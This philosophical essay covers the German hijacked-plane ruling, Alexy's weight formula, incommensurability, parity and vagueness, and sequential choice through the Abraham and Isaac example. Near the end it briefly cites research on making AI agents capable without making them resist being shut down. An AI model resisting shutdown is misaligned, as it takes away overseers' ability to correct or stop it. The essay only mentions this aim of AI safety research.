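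A simple calculation shows how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose there are 100 innocent people on the plane and 1,000 in the building it is heading for, and let p be the probability that the hijackers will hit the building. If they don't, the plane lands safely. Shooting kills 100 people, and holding fire kills 1,100 × p on average. A minister who wants only to minimise expected deaths should shoot once p exceeds 100/1,100, or about 9 per cent. If ministers shot at 10 per cent, nine out of ten of the planes they shot down would otherwise have landed safely. A rule that requires much more certainty than that, as the Act did, already gives more weight to deaths the state causes than to deaths it fails to prevent.

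The court also rejected the argument that passengers consent to this risk by boarding, calling it "an entirely preposterous fiction", and it refused to regard them as part of the weapon. It held that the state must protect the people on the ground, but only by constitutional means. It left open whether citizens could owe their lives to the community when an attack threatens the state's existence, because the Act dealt with lesser emergencies. It also left open whether a minister who gave the order anyway would be guilty of a crime.

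The court treated planes carrying only attackers differently. People who steer a plane at a building are responsible for what follows and can stop it at any time by turning away, so shooting them down does not treat them as objects. Here the court did weigh lives, holding that saving the people on the ground could justify killing the attackers, whose claim weighed less because they had created the danger. But it struck down the power even for these planes, because the federal parliament had no authority to create it. At the time, the court read the Basic Law as barring the armed forces from using military weapons when helping with a disaster.

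### The cost of the rule

If the minister somehow knows that the plane will hit the building, following the rule in the example means that 1,000 more people die and the passengers live a few minutes longer. This is the main philosophical criticism of the judgment. The critics can accept that every life has equal value, because counting lives equally is their reason for preferring 100 deaths to 1,100.

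They can also question whether the state would be using the passengers as a means. Someone who kills a healthy person for organs needs that person for the plan to work, but the minister does not need the passengers and would be relieved to learn that the plane was empty. Many philosophers would call the passengers' deaths a foreseen side effect, which some think is easier to justify than killing someone as a means. The court has a broader idea of treating people as objects, which covers any case where the state decides on its own authority that innocent people will die to benefit others.

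That is a coherent idea, but the people in the building could complain that the state disregards them too. The court's answer depends on treating the state's two duties differently. The state must not kill innocent people, but it may choose among lawful means of protecting them. This will not persuade anyone who sees no moral difference between killing and failing to save. Even someone who sees a difference still has to decide whether it is large enough to outweigh a thousand deaths. The court's position is that no number of deaths would justify the killing.

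### Alexy's weight formula

Constitutional courts seldom refuse to weigh. In Germany and many other countries they use a test called *proportionality*. A measure that restricts a right must help to achieve its aim, must be the mildest means that would work equally well, and must not harm the right more than the aim can justify. The last part requires balancing, and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas complained that there are no rational standards for it. The legal philosopher Robert Alexy tried to show that it has a rational structure. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, gives a *weight formula* for a conflict between two principles, A and B:

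**Weight of A relative to B = (seriousness × importance × reliability for A) / (seriousness × importance × reliability for B)**

- **Seriousness** is how badly the measure would harm A or, on the other side, how badly B would suffer without it.
- **Importance** is how much the principle matters apart from the case. Life ranks above the general freedom to do as one likes.
- **Reliability** is how well supported the factual assumptions are.

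Seriousness and importance each score 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious or high. Reliability scores 1 for reliable assumptions, ½ for plausible ones and ¼ for ones merely not evidently false, so doubt reduces a side's weight.

Alexy's first example is a German decision on health warnings for tobacco. Having to print a warning interferes only lightly with a producer's freedom to pursue its trade, so the interference scores 1. The health risks of smoking are grave, so they score 4. If importance and reliability are the same on both sides, they cancel out, and the weight of the producer's freedom is 1/4. The measure is justified if the result is below 1 and violates the right if it is above 1. At exactly 1 there is a stalemate, and the legislature may decide either way. The quotient compares freedom to trade with health only for this measure, not in general. A total ban on tobacco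 would be a serious interference, scoring 4, and if the health reasons still scored 4, the result would be 4/4, which leaves the choice to parliament.

In the second example, which involves no costs or medical statistics, a lower court ordered the satirical magazine *Titanic* to pay a paraplegic reserve officer 12,000 marks for calling him a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". The Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with free expression, which scores 4. "Born Murderer" belonged to a running joke about people's names at birth, so the injury to the officer was moderate at most, scoring no more than 2. Dividing the interference by the injury gives at least 4/2, so damages for that phrase were unconstitutional. "Cripple" was a serious humiliation, which gives 4/4, and the court let those damages stand.

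Alexy doesn't apply the formula to the hijacked plane, but we can. The passengers' side scores 4 × 4 × 1, because shooting is practically certain to kill them. If an attack on the building is only plausible, the other side scores 4 × 4 × ½. The quotient is 2, so shooting is forbidden. If the attack is certain, the quotient falls to 1 and parliament may authorise the shooting. The formula therefore supports the court's verdict only while the attack is uncertain. The number of people on each side also doesn't affect the result, unless a larger number makes the harm more serious.

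### The line and the rock

US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia compared this kind of balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy, a remark that Veel quotes in *Incommensurability, Proportionality, and Rational Legal Decision-Making*. Grégoire Webber objects that judges are told to realise each principle as far as possible but rarely name a common standard for comparing them. Timothy Endicott argues that if two interests have no common measure, judges cannot simply discover which is weightier, though there may still be good reasons to let them decide. Stavros Tsakyrakis objects on moral grounds that talk of weights distracts judges from asking whether an interest should count at all. For example, a judge who weighs a majority's wish to silence a speaker has already misunderstood free speech.

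Alexy replies that judges compare how much an insult and 12,000 marks each matter under the constitution, rather than comparing the two directly. He argues that the constitution provides a shared point of view and that a scale with three grades is enough to express the answer. Virgílio Afonso da Silva adds that, even without a common unit, a judge can see that a trivial restriction of one right matters less than a grave threat to another. Lawyers will dispute the grades, but they also dispute the premises of other legal arguments. Chapman (2013), in *Incommensurability, Proportionality, and Defeasibility*, argues that even if values are incommensurable, one can compare the proportion to which a measure satisfies each. He acknowledges a further problem about the public significance of those proportions.

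These replies work for cases like the tobacco warnings, since one can compare a line that is short for a line with a rock that is heavy for a rock. They run into trouble when both are middling. Boot (2020), in *Compromise Between Incommensurable Ethical Values*, argues that no amount of one incommensurable value is even roughly equal to any amount of another. He compares a fair policy with a series of less fair ones that produce more and more welfare. Those with the most welfare are better than the fair policy and those with the least are worse, but he holds that the two considerations balance at no point in the series, so any compromise will be partly arbitrary. Alexy can accommodate some of this, because a crude scale produces many stalemates, and a stalemate leaves the choice to the legislature. But his formula represents every stalemate as equality, which Boot would deny.

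The formula has another weakness, which comes from multiplying the grades. As long as seriousness is the only factor, any rising numbers give the same verdict, and coarse grades are enough. That changes if importance counts too. Suppose that a measure interferes moderately with a principle of moderate importance, and that without it a principle of low importance would suffer seriously:

| Scores for light, moderate, serious | First principle | Second principle | Result |
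|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 | Stalemate |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 1 = 3 | First prevails |
| 1, 2, 5 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 5 × 1 = 5 | Second prevails |

Alexy prefers scores that double because he thinks a right resists interference more and more strongly as the interference gets worse. On a finer scale of nine grades, from 1 to 256, life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub gives a quotient of 256, whereas subtracting ranks from 1 to 9 would give only 8. This supports scores that rise steeply, but it does not show that each should be exactly twice the last, or that importance should follow the same pattern as seriousness.

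Alexy himself says that the numbers only illustrate judgements, and he sometimes works backwards from a verdict. For example, the court upheld the ban on cannabis although the evidence that it was necessary was merely plausible. Even if the danger to health was serious, the case for the ban scored only 4 × ½ = 2, so the interference with liberty cannot have scored more than 2. Alexy concludes that the court must have thought the interference moderate at most. Working backwards helps reveal what a judge has assumed, so that critics can challenge it, but it doesn't show that the ban was justified. Scalia's objection still applies to close cases, because the formula cannot supply the judgement about which side matters more.

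### Writing a refusal into a model

In the case of the hijacked planes, both sides consist of human lives, which can be counted. The court's refusal to weigh those lives therefore can't be explained by the lack of a common metric, as with the line and the rock. *Comparison Excluding Commitments*, an article about trade disputes, treats that lack as only one of two kinds of incommensurability. As its title suggests, a commitment can also exclude a comparison that would otherwise be possible.

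A weighted sum can represent great reluctance to kill. Suppose the minister adds up all deaths and counts each innocent person whom the state kills m extra times. In the earlier example, if the attack is certain, shooting scores 100 + 100m and holding fire scores 1,100, so holding fire is better if m is above 10. But no finite m rules out shooting in every case, because shooting is better once there are more than 100m people on the ground. With an m of 1,000, that takes more than 100,000 people.

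*Strict priority* does rule it out. The model ranks options first by how many innocent people the state kills and uses total deaths only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters are the same. Philosophers call this a lexical ordering. It ranks every pair of options consistently, but no finite set of weights gives the same results for every possible number of people.

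A *constraint* goes further by removing the forbidden options before the ranking starts. Robert Nozick called such rules *side constraints*. The two approaches differ when killing would reduce the number of killings. Suppose a general is about to shoot down two airliners unlawfully, and the minister can stop him only by shooting down a third airliner of the same size. Under strict priority the minister should shoot, because the state will then kill fewer people, but a constraint forbids it. The judgment reads more like a constraint, because the court asked whether the state may ever kill in this way, not how it could do so least often.

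Both approaches have trouble with small risks. Almost everything a state does, such as sending ambulances through red lights or having police chase cars, carries some chance of killing an innocent person. A constraint against any such chance would forbid most state action. Under strict priority, a one-in-a-billion difference in the chance of killing someone would outrank every other consideration. But if the rule covers only deaths that are certain, the minister may fire at a plane that has a 99 per cent chance of carrying passengers.

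The obvious solution, a probability threshold, can absurdly permit two orders but forbid a single order with the same effect. Suppose the minister may shoot down a plane if the chance that innocent people are on board is below 5 per cent, and that for each of two suspicious planes the chance is 4 per cent, independently of the other. He may order each plane shot down separately. But he may not give a single order to shoot down both, because the chance that at least one has innocent people on board is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8 per cent. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a problem of this kind for absolute moral rules in 2006.

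One could apply the threshold to each potential victim instead of each order. That removes the absurdity but permits a policy that exposes each of a million people to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, which kills ten of them on average. To object to that policy, the state has to compare the ten deaths with what the policy achieves, as regulators do when they price small risks.

The Federal Constitutional Court met the same difficulty when it discussed planes carrying only attackers, because falling debris could kill people below. It did not extend the ban to this risk. It noted advice not to shoot a plane down where debris would certainly harm people in a densely populated area, and otherwise left the minister to consider the risk in each case. It also accepted that he could act without proof that no innocent people were on board, as long as nothing indicated that there were. The court therefore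 refused to weigh the lives of people whom the state knows it would almost certainly kill, but it set no probability at which this refusal begins to apply.

### Programming a car in advance

In 2017, the Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving, appointed by the German transport minister, published 20 guidelines. For unavoidable accidents, the commission ruled out distinguishing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, or offsetting victims against one another. It followed the 2006 judgment, while noting that the court's position was controversial in both law and ethics. But it also said programming cars to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable.

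The commission reconciles these positions by looking at risk before anyone knows who the victims will be. Suppose a car must hit either one pedestrian or a group of five, and everybody is equally likely to be any of the six. If the choice is random, each person's risk of being hit is one half. If the car always hits the smaller group, the risk falls to one sixth for everyone, including whoever turns out to be the victim. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify beforehand but lowers the risk for all.

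The argument holds only if the programming reduces everyone's risk equally, which the commission makes a condition. In practice, the reduction is not exactly equal. For someone who always walks alone, the same rule raises the risk in this kind of accident from one half to certainty.

The hijacking law also may not have been as different as the commission suggests. Parliament passed it before anyone knew who would be on the plane, and most people spend far more time in buildings than in the air. A law that sacrificed the passengers might therefore have lowered almost everyone's risk. The court's reply to the argument from consent does not answer this argument, because a rule can be in people's interest even if they never agreed to it. The cases do differ in that a minister would order the deaths of particular people already on a particular plane, while a programmer sets a general rule long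 before any accident. It is unclear whether that difference justifies opposite answers.

The commission could not agree on emergencies in which several lives are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many to save. It thought saving the most people might be reasonable in such cases, and called for more research. If the attack is certain, the hijacked airliner is arguably such a case too.

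### Who gets the last intensive care bed

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people with severe disabilities complained that German law did nothing to protect them if hospitals ran short of intensive care beds. In December 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court (2021) agreed, citing the constitutional ban on disadvantaging people because of disability, and ordered the legislature to act. The court repeated that dignity forbids weighing life against life, but said this does not stop a legislature from setting criteria for allocating scarce treatment.

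The court accepted one criterion, the patient's chance of surviving the acute illness, and rejected long-term life expectancy. Suppose one patient has a 70 per cent chance of surviving the illness and would then live for two years, and another has a 60 per cent chance and would then live for forty. The first patient has 1.4 expected years of life and the second has 24, but the first has priority under the court's criterion. The American lung score, by contrast, gives points for expected survival up to five years after a transplant.

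So the number of survivors does matter in triage. If ten beds go to patients with a 90 per cent chance of survival instead of patients with a 30 per cent chance, nine people survive on average instead of three. The court saw no conflict with dignity, because the criterion is based on what treatment can achieve rather than what a life is worth. The hospital also has to leave somebody without a bed, whereas the minister can always refrain from shooting.

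Parliament adopted the short-term criterion in December 2022 and told doctors not to consider disability, age or frailty. It also forbade them to take a bed from a patient already in treatment and give it to someone else. A rule that only maximised survivors would permit this whenever the new patient had the better chance, so the law again distinguished between withholding help and taking it away.

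In an order published in November 2025, the court declared the whole provision void. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), doctors had complained that the law violated their freedom of conscience and their freedom to practise their profession. The conscience complaint failed because they had not described specific treatment decisions. The complaint about professional freedom succeeded because the law restricted how doctors treat patients, and the federal parliament had no authority to pass it. Two of the eight judges dissented. The ruling was not a change of mind about triage, since the majority did not examine whether short-term survival was the right criterion or whether doctors may reassign a bed.

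The duty to protect disabled patients remains, but the rule meant to fulfil it is no longer in force. The court indicated that the 16 states could pass similar rules. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state commissioners for people with disabilities urged the states to agree quickly on uniform rules.

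## Two careers, neither of them better

The German court refused to make a comparison that the numbers made possible. In other cases people are willing to compare two options but cannot say which is better. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who is equally suited to being a lawyer or a clarinettist, is equally likely to succeed as either, and must choose between them. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem equally good either. If they were, a small pay rise in one ought to settle the choice, and it does not seem to.

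### The small-improvement argument

Ronald de Sousa introduced this kind of reasoning in 1974. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls it the *small-improvement argument*. For the two careers it runs as follows:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The clarinet career with slightly better pay is better than the original clarinet career.
3. The better-paid clarinet career is still not better than the legal career.
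4. So the two original careers are not equally good.
5. If two options are comparable, then one is better or they are equally good.
6. So the two careers are incomparable.

Step 4 follows from the first three because, if the original careers were equally good, anything better than one of them would also be better than the other. Chang calls step 5 the *Trichotomy Thesis*. Philosophers have four main accounts of such cases, and each treats the argument differently:

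| Account | What it makes of the argument |
|---|---|
| Incomparability | Every step is true. |
| Parity | Steps 1 to 4 are true, but step 5 is false. |
| Vagueness | Steps 1 and 3 are not true, because it is indeterminate which career is better. |
| Complete ranking | Step 1 or step 3 is false, though perhaps nobody can say which. |

### A range of weights

A formal model can reproduce the puzzle. Suppose the clarinet career scores 9 for art and 4 for security, and the legal career scores 5 and 8. The person's values limit the weight on art to between 0.4 and 0.6 but don't fix it exactly. One career counts as better only if it scores higher at every weight in that range, the same method that left Kuwait and Costa Rica unranked. The pay rise lifts the clarinet career's security score from 4 to 4.4.

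| Weight on art | Clarinet | Better-paid clarinet | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.0 | 6.24 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 0.6 | 7.0 | 7.16 | 6.2 |

The original clarinet career beats law only when the weight on art exceeds 0.5, so neither is better at every admissible weight. The better-paid clarinet career beats the original at every weight, but it beats law only when the weight on art exceeds about 0.47. All three premises therefore hold. In this model, the clarinet career would beat law at every admissible weight if its security rose above 5.33, and law would always win if the clarinet's security fell below 2.

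The same table can count against the argument. Suppose one of these weights is the right one. If it is below 0.5, law is better, and if it is above 0.5, the clarinet is better, so premise 1 is false either way. If it is exactly 0.5, the original careers tie and premise 1 is true, but the better-paid clarinet career is then better than law, so premise 3 is false. No single weight makes all the premises true. Anyone who accepts them all must therefore deny that a single weight is right, and the table neither supports nor refutes that denial.

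### Incomparable careers

Raz accepts the premises and concludes that the careers cannot be compared. An advantage of his view is that someone who knows both professions well, and who thinks that neither is better and that a little more money would not change this, need not be mistaken. The view also has a plausible explanation for these judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the musical career may offer aesthetic value and the legal career the value of serving one's fellow citizens, and that there may be no fact about how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. Raz does not deny that language is often vague, but he regards vagueness as a separate phenomenon. He thinks that if two careers are incomparable, it is simply false that one is better or that they are equally good.

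Careers in music and law can sometimes be compared. A distinguished legal career is better than the career of a clarinettist who can barely play and cannot pay the rent. The difference between the two kinds of value is therefore not enough to prevent comparison, and Raz needs to explain where comparability ends. In the model it ends abruptly. The clarinet career is unranked against law with a security score of 5.3, but better than law with a score of 5.4.

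### Chang's fourth relation

Chang uses this difficulty to argue for parity, in what she calls the *chaining argument*. The hopeless clarinettist's career is clearly comparable with the lawyer's because it is worse. A series of small improvements, each in a single respect, can turn it into Raz's original clarinet career. Chang finds it very hard to believe that any such step could make two comparable options incomparable. If no step can, the original clarinet career is comparable with law too. But the small-improvement argument has already ruled out the three usual relations between them, so there must be a fourth, which she calls parity. Her own example compares Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity, starting from a very bad invented sculptor called Talentlessi.

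Chang admits that the principle about small steps has exceptions. Suppose one situation is better than another only if somebody gains and nobody loses, and otherwise the two are incomparable. If two people's levels of well-being are 10 and 9 in the first situation, and 9 and 10 in the second, the situations are incomparable. Raising the first person's level in the second situation from 9 to 10 makes it better than the first, so a single point makes them comparable. She therefore restricts the principle to cases where people compare options by balancing considerations against each other, not by applying a rule like this.

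The restriction gives Raz a possible reply. The model of admissible weights uses a very similar rule, with weights in place of people: one career has to be at least as good as the other on all the weights. If careers could be compared only by that rule, small steps could create or remove incomparability, and the chain would break. Chang can answer that people do balance a high salary against pleasant working conditions. She can also read "unranked" as "on a par", so that the step from 5.3 to 5.4 changes which relation holds but not whether the careers are comparable.

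A more serious worry is that the chain resembles a very old fallacy, the *sorites* argument. Losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, but it does not follow that a man with no hair isn't bald. The inference seems convincing because the boundary of "bald" is vague. *Heaps and Chains* (Elson 2014) argues that the chaining argument seems convincing because "is comparable with" is vague too. Chang's first reply is that comparability, unlike baldness, does not seem to come in degrees, though she concedes that this may not be decisive. Her argument works by elimination, so it succeeds only if she can rule out vagueness.

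### Broome's case for vagueness

The economist and philosopher John Broome thinks that neither career seems better only because it is vague which one is. He holds one career fixed, say law, and lines up versions of the other from worst to best, in this case by increasing the clarinettist's security. Law is better at one end, the clarinet is better at the other, and neither seems better in a zone between them. Raz and Chang think it is false throughout this zone that either career is better. Broome's *collapsing argument* aims to show that such a zone is impossible.

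Since "better" is a vague word, the zone should have blurred edges. Suppose the clarinet career with a security of 5.1 lies on the upper edge. Then it is neither true nor false that this career is better than law, but it is false that law is better than this career. Broome's *collapsing principle* is that if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. The idea is that A has a clear advantage, which is all it takes to be better. But then the clarinet career is better than law, which contradicts the supposition that it is a borderline case. A zone where both claims are false therefore cannot have blurred edges. Broome concludes that there is no such zone, and that everywhere in the gap it is neither true nor false that one of the careers is better.

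The argument depends heavily on its principle, and Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl offer a counterexample in *The case for comparability* (2022). Sculptors are soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is now indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. It is false that the original bronze is heavier than the statue, and not false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By the principle, the statue is heavier. The same reasoning makes the original bronze and the crown together heavier than the statue. The statue's weight would then fall between that of the original bronze and that of the bronze plus the crown, as if only part of the crown belonged to the statue. Erik Carlson had already called the principle dubious in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004).

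The vagueness account can survive without the collapsing principle. In a later paper, *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, Broome gives two general arguments for his view, neither of which he considers conclusive, and a third based on the connection between betterness and what people ought to do. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson argues that vagueness explains most of the puzzling features of these cases without the principle. It certainly explains why a small improvement usually doesn't settle the comparison. If the boundary between "worse than law" and "better than law" is wide and blurred, a slightly better clarinet career will usually still be inside it, just as a man on the border of baldness usually stays there when he loses one more hair.

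One of Chang's two objections is that the cases feel different. When a man is on the border of baldness, people are about as willing to call him bald as not bald. When two careers are hard to compare, people are inclined to judge that neither is better, but they aren't also inclined to judge that one is.

Her other objection is that people may not settle hard comparisons arbitrarily, as they may settle borderline cases of a word like "bald". Suppose Jack must sort a borderline bald man into a pile marked "bald" or one marked "not bald". He may as well toss a coin, and if Jill chooses the other pile, they have no real disagreement. If Jack says Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo and Jill denies it, they do disagree, and each can give reasons. Chang thinks the same is true of weights. Whether originality matters more than clarity to philosophical talent is a real question, so nobody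 may answer it by picking a weight arbitrarily.

This second objection is the stronger of the two, but Dorr and colleagues have a good reply. A row of careers, alternately in music and law, could run from dreadful to excellent, with neighbours so closely matched that neither seems better. Someone who judges them this way will also be unwilling to say, at any point in the row, that one career is good and the next is not. But the first career is not good and the last one is, so "good career" must be a vague term. Serious disagreement is compatible with this vagueness, since people can still argue seriously about whether a career in the middle of the row is good, and few would settle the matter by tossing a coin. Chang anticipates this kind of answer and says that it requires a new theory of vagueness, since existing theories let people settle borderline cases as they please. She may be right,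 but the need for a better theory of vague evaluative words is not evidence that the careers are on a par.

### A complete ranking after all

Donald Regan takes the simplest view, that either one career is better or the two are exactly equal in value, even if we cannot tell which. People easily get such complicated comparisons wrong.

Chang replies that ignorance is an implausible explanation in some cases. If you have tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, and you judge that neither tastes better to you, it is odd to suggest that one of them does without your knowing it. A slightly more fragrant tea would not have to taste better than the coffee either. For cases where people lack the authority they have over their own tastes, she imagines an appointments committee that has read everything two philosophers have written, consulted experts around the world and concluded that neither has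 shown more talent. The committee has positive evidence for its conclusion, not just a lack of evidence for the alternatives. This example is weaker than the drinks, because a committee that could not detect a small difference might reach the same conclusion.

Another of her arguments does not require anyone to judge a particular pair. Suppose one extra dollar of salary can never turn the clarinet career from worse than law to better. Many extra dollars can, so at some salary in between, neither career is better. They cannot be equally good at that salary, because then fifty cents less would make the clarinet career worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a single dollar would turn it from worse to better. Anyone who believes in a complete ranking has to accept that, somewhere on the scale, one dollar does make this difference.

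Dorr and colleagues accept it. They argue that a complete ranking is part of the logic of comparative words. If somebody says that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, everyone infers that Kyle's is better, which would be a mistake if the papers could be incomparable. Their most powerful argument uses the principle that a good career is better than one that is not good. It has these steps:

- Suppose two clarinet careers differ by $10 a year, and some legal career is incomparable with both.
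- If that can happen at one salary, it should be able to happen at any other, since the same difficult trade-offs between music and law arise everywhere on the scale.
- Somewhere between a miserable clarinet career and a splendid one, a step of $10 leads from a career that is not good to one that is.
- Take the legal career that is supposedly incomparable with both sides of that step. If it is good, it is better than the lower-paid clarinet career. If it is not good, the higher-paid clarinet career is better than it.

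Either way, the legal career is comparable with one of them. A defender of incomparability could say that incomparability disappears at exactly this boundary. But the same argument applies to "very good" and "among the best", so incomparability would have to disappear in many places for no apparent reason.

Suppose that, in the clarinet model, a career is good if it scores above 6.1 at every admissible weight. Law scores between 6.2 and 6.8, so it is good. The clarinet career scores only 6.0 when the weight on art is 0.4, so it is not. Rejecting the principle would mean accepting that law is still not better than the clarinet career. A defender of incomparability could avoid this by holding that it is indeterminate whether the clarinet career is good, but that reintroduces vagueness. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) answers the arguments that rely on this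 principle and maintains that incomparability is possible.

Dorr and colleagues think the ranking is complete, and that the premises of the small-improvement argument seem true because of vagueness, not ordinary ignorance. (On Williamson's account, vagueness is a kind of ignorance too.) In their view, it is definite that one career is better or the two are equal, but not definite which. People who say "neither is better" may mean only that neither is definitely better, just as they might say that a man with thinning hair is neither bald nor not bald. Dorr and colleagues also suspect that the argument proves too much. When the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, it would be silly to object that one more term of teaching would have put one of them ahead. People normally use "equally good" loosely, and the argument may rely on a loose standard in premise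 1 and a strict one in premise 2.

The main difficulty for this account is explaining what could make one exact ranking correct. Dorr and colleagues answer that every vague word raises the same problem. If there is a sharp line between good careers and the rest, a one-cent difference in pay can put two careers on opposite sides of it, and an exact exchange rate between art and security is no stranger than that. This is a fair answer to anyone who already accepts sharp but elusive boundaries for words like "bald", but it gives others a reason to doubt both those boundaries and the exact exchange rate.

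### When a large improvement is not enough

Boot starts from the absence of an exact exchange rate in *Problems of Incommensurability*. He considers a health service that can afford to treat 500 of 1,000 patients. Half of the 1,000 are very ill and would each gain one year of healthy life from the treatment. The others are less ill and would each gain two. Treating the sickest yields 500 healthy years and treating the others yields 1,000, and Boot thinks neither policy is better. If the less ill would instead gain four years each, or 2,000 in total, the second policy would be hugely improved, but he finds it plausible that it still would not be better than treating the sickest. If the original policies had been even roughly equal, doubling the benefit of one should have made it better.

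Boot calls such options *incompletely comparable*. They can be compared on each value separately, and overall when one of the differences is trivial, but no determinate weights exist for comparing them overall when both differences are significant. This requires that the values have no common unit and that neither is clearly more important. Boot objects to Chang's description of parity as a kind of imprecise equality, and to a similar idea of Derek Parfit's, because they make a serious conflict sound like a near tie. Parfit thought that someone might reasonably save their own life instead of saving two strangers, or even two thousand. Boot finds it strange to call two options imprecisely equal when one of them could become a thousand times better and still not be better than the other.

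As evidence, Boot cites a study in which Erik Nord asked people how much total health benefit they would give up to favour the worst-off. Their answers implied weights that differed by a factor of up to 70. Boot admits that disagreement doesn't prove there is no right weight, but he finds it hard to believe that one respondent was right and all the other well-informed people were wrong.

His examples are a good reason not to treat every hard choice as a near tie. They are less useful for deciding between the accounts, because in the model a large improvement differs from a small one only in requiring a wider range of weights. If the weight on art could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, the clarinettist's security could rise from 0 to 7.5 without the career overtaking law. A wide range is compatible with incomparability and with a very imprecise form of parity. It is also compatible with vagueness,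 since Broome denies that a vague zone has to be narrow or unimportant.

### Where the range comes from

The model assumes quite a lot about the person choosing. It scores each career exactly on art and security, although how much art a career contains may be as unclear as how much art matters. It also takes as given the limits of 0.4 and 0.6, which mean that the person would give up at least two thirds of a point of security for a point of art, but never more than one and a half. Someone who cannot name a single exchange rate may find it no easier to name the highest and lowest they would accept.

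An analyst could instead take the limits from a survey, but a range built from many people's answers measures how much they disagree, even though each of Nord's respondents might have had a complete ranking. To represent a gap in one person's values, the range has to consist of weights that person could reasonably adopt.

Sharp limits on the admissible weights create a further problem. The clarinet career with a security of 5.1 overtakes law at a weight of about 0.42. If the admissible weights start at 0.4, the two careers are unranked, and if they start at 0.45, the clarinet career is better. If it is unclear where the range starts, it is also unclear whether the clarinet career is better, though law is not better in either case. Broome's collapsing principle rules out this combination. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, argues that it is possible and shows how to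 add vagueness to a formal model that already allows several kinds of incommensurability. In his approach, one option is better than another if everyone ought to prefer it, and neither is better if reasonable people may prefer either. The admissible weights would then represent permissible preferences, and it could be vague which preferences are permissible.

A model of this kind can contain both a real gap and vagueness about its edges, but it cannot identify which of them a particular case involves. Nicolas Espinoza makes a similar criticism of the original argument in *The small improvement argument* (2008), saying that it fails to distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy due to vagueness. Chang herself notes that the weights for a hard comparison may have the same structure as the possible ways of making a vague word precise. The weights from 0.4 to 0.6 could be different ways of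 making "better career" precise, in which case the person could adopt any of them without making a mistake. Or they could be competing judgements about how much art matters in a life, and then picking one at random would not answer the question that made the choice hard.

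## Abraham and Isaac: how to act when values do not settle the choice

Philosophers disagree about why two careers can be unranked, but a person choosing between them still has to act, and more choices usually follow. John Broome's 2001 essay *Are Intentions Reasons?* uses the story of Abraham to show how a series of choices can go wrong. God orders Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him there. Obeying would show submission to God, and disobeying would save Isaac's life. Broome assumes that nothing fixes how much submission counts against Isaac's life, so neither option is better, and they are not equally good either.

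It therefore seems permissible for Abraham to obey, and he sets out. At the foot of the mountain, he reconsiders. Turning back is now worse than staying at home, because he has badly damaged his son's trust. But a slightly worse way of saving Isaac can still be unranked against killing him, just as a slightly worse-paid clarinet career can be against law. So turning back seems permissible too. If he turns back, he will have damaged his son's trust without obeying, when he could have kept that trust by staying at home.

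Many readers will think Abraham plainly ought to save Isaac. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), which discusses Broome's story, offers a milder example. Kay cannot rank a two-month painting course against a beach holiday with her children, whether the holiday lasts six days or seven. She could turn down the seven-day holiday for the course and later drop the course for the six-day holiday.

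A range of weights reproduces the problem. Suppose Abraham scores each course of action from 0 to 10 for obedience and for family, and his values limit the weight on obedience to between 0.4 and 0.6:

| Course of action | Obedience | Family | Total at 0.4 | Total at 0.5 | Total at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 10 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Set out, then turn back | 0 | 9 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
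| Sacrifice Isaac | 10 | 0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Staying at home beats turning back at every weight, and the sacrifice is unranked against both. Setting out to perform the sacrifice makes sense only if the weight on obedience is at least 0.5, and turning back only if that weight is at most about 0.47. So at every weight at least one of the two choices was a mistake, but if no single weight is correct, there may be no fact about which one.

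Circular preferences cause a different problem. Someone who prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay a dollar for each swap and end up with the original computer and three dollars less. These preferences compel the person to accept a loss, while Abraham's only allow it. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which aims to make AI agents capable without making them resist being shut down, calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if it never accepts one at all. Abraham is unexploitable, but he needs some further rule to be opportunistic.

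### Letting the past decide, planning ahead, or taking the loss

One such rule is never to take an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. It would stop Kay from taking the shorter holiday after refusing the longer one, and to follow it she only has to remember what she refused. But Abraham has turned down staying at home, and turning back is worse than that. The rule therefore forbids him to turn back and requires him to kill Isaac, although it was meant to prevent a fairly small loss and nothing about the killing has changed.

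That rule separates what a person may choose from what the person prefers. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley reaches a similar conclusion from a choice between a scuba diving holiday and a safari. He argues that people can leave options unranked and still choose rationally over time, but that the link between what they prefer and what they may choose is subtler than theorists usually assume.

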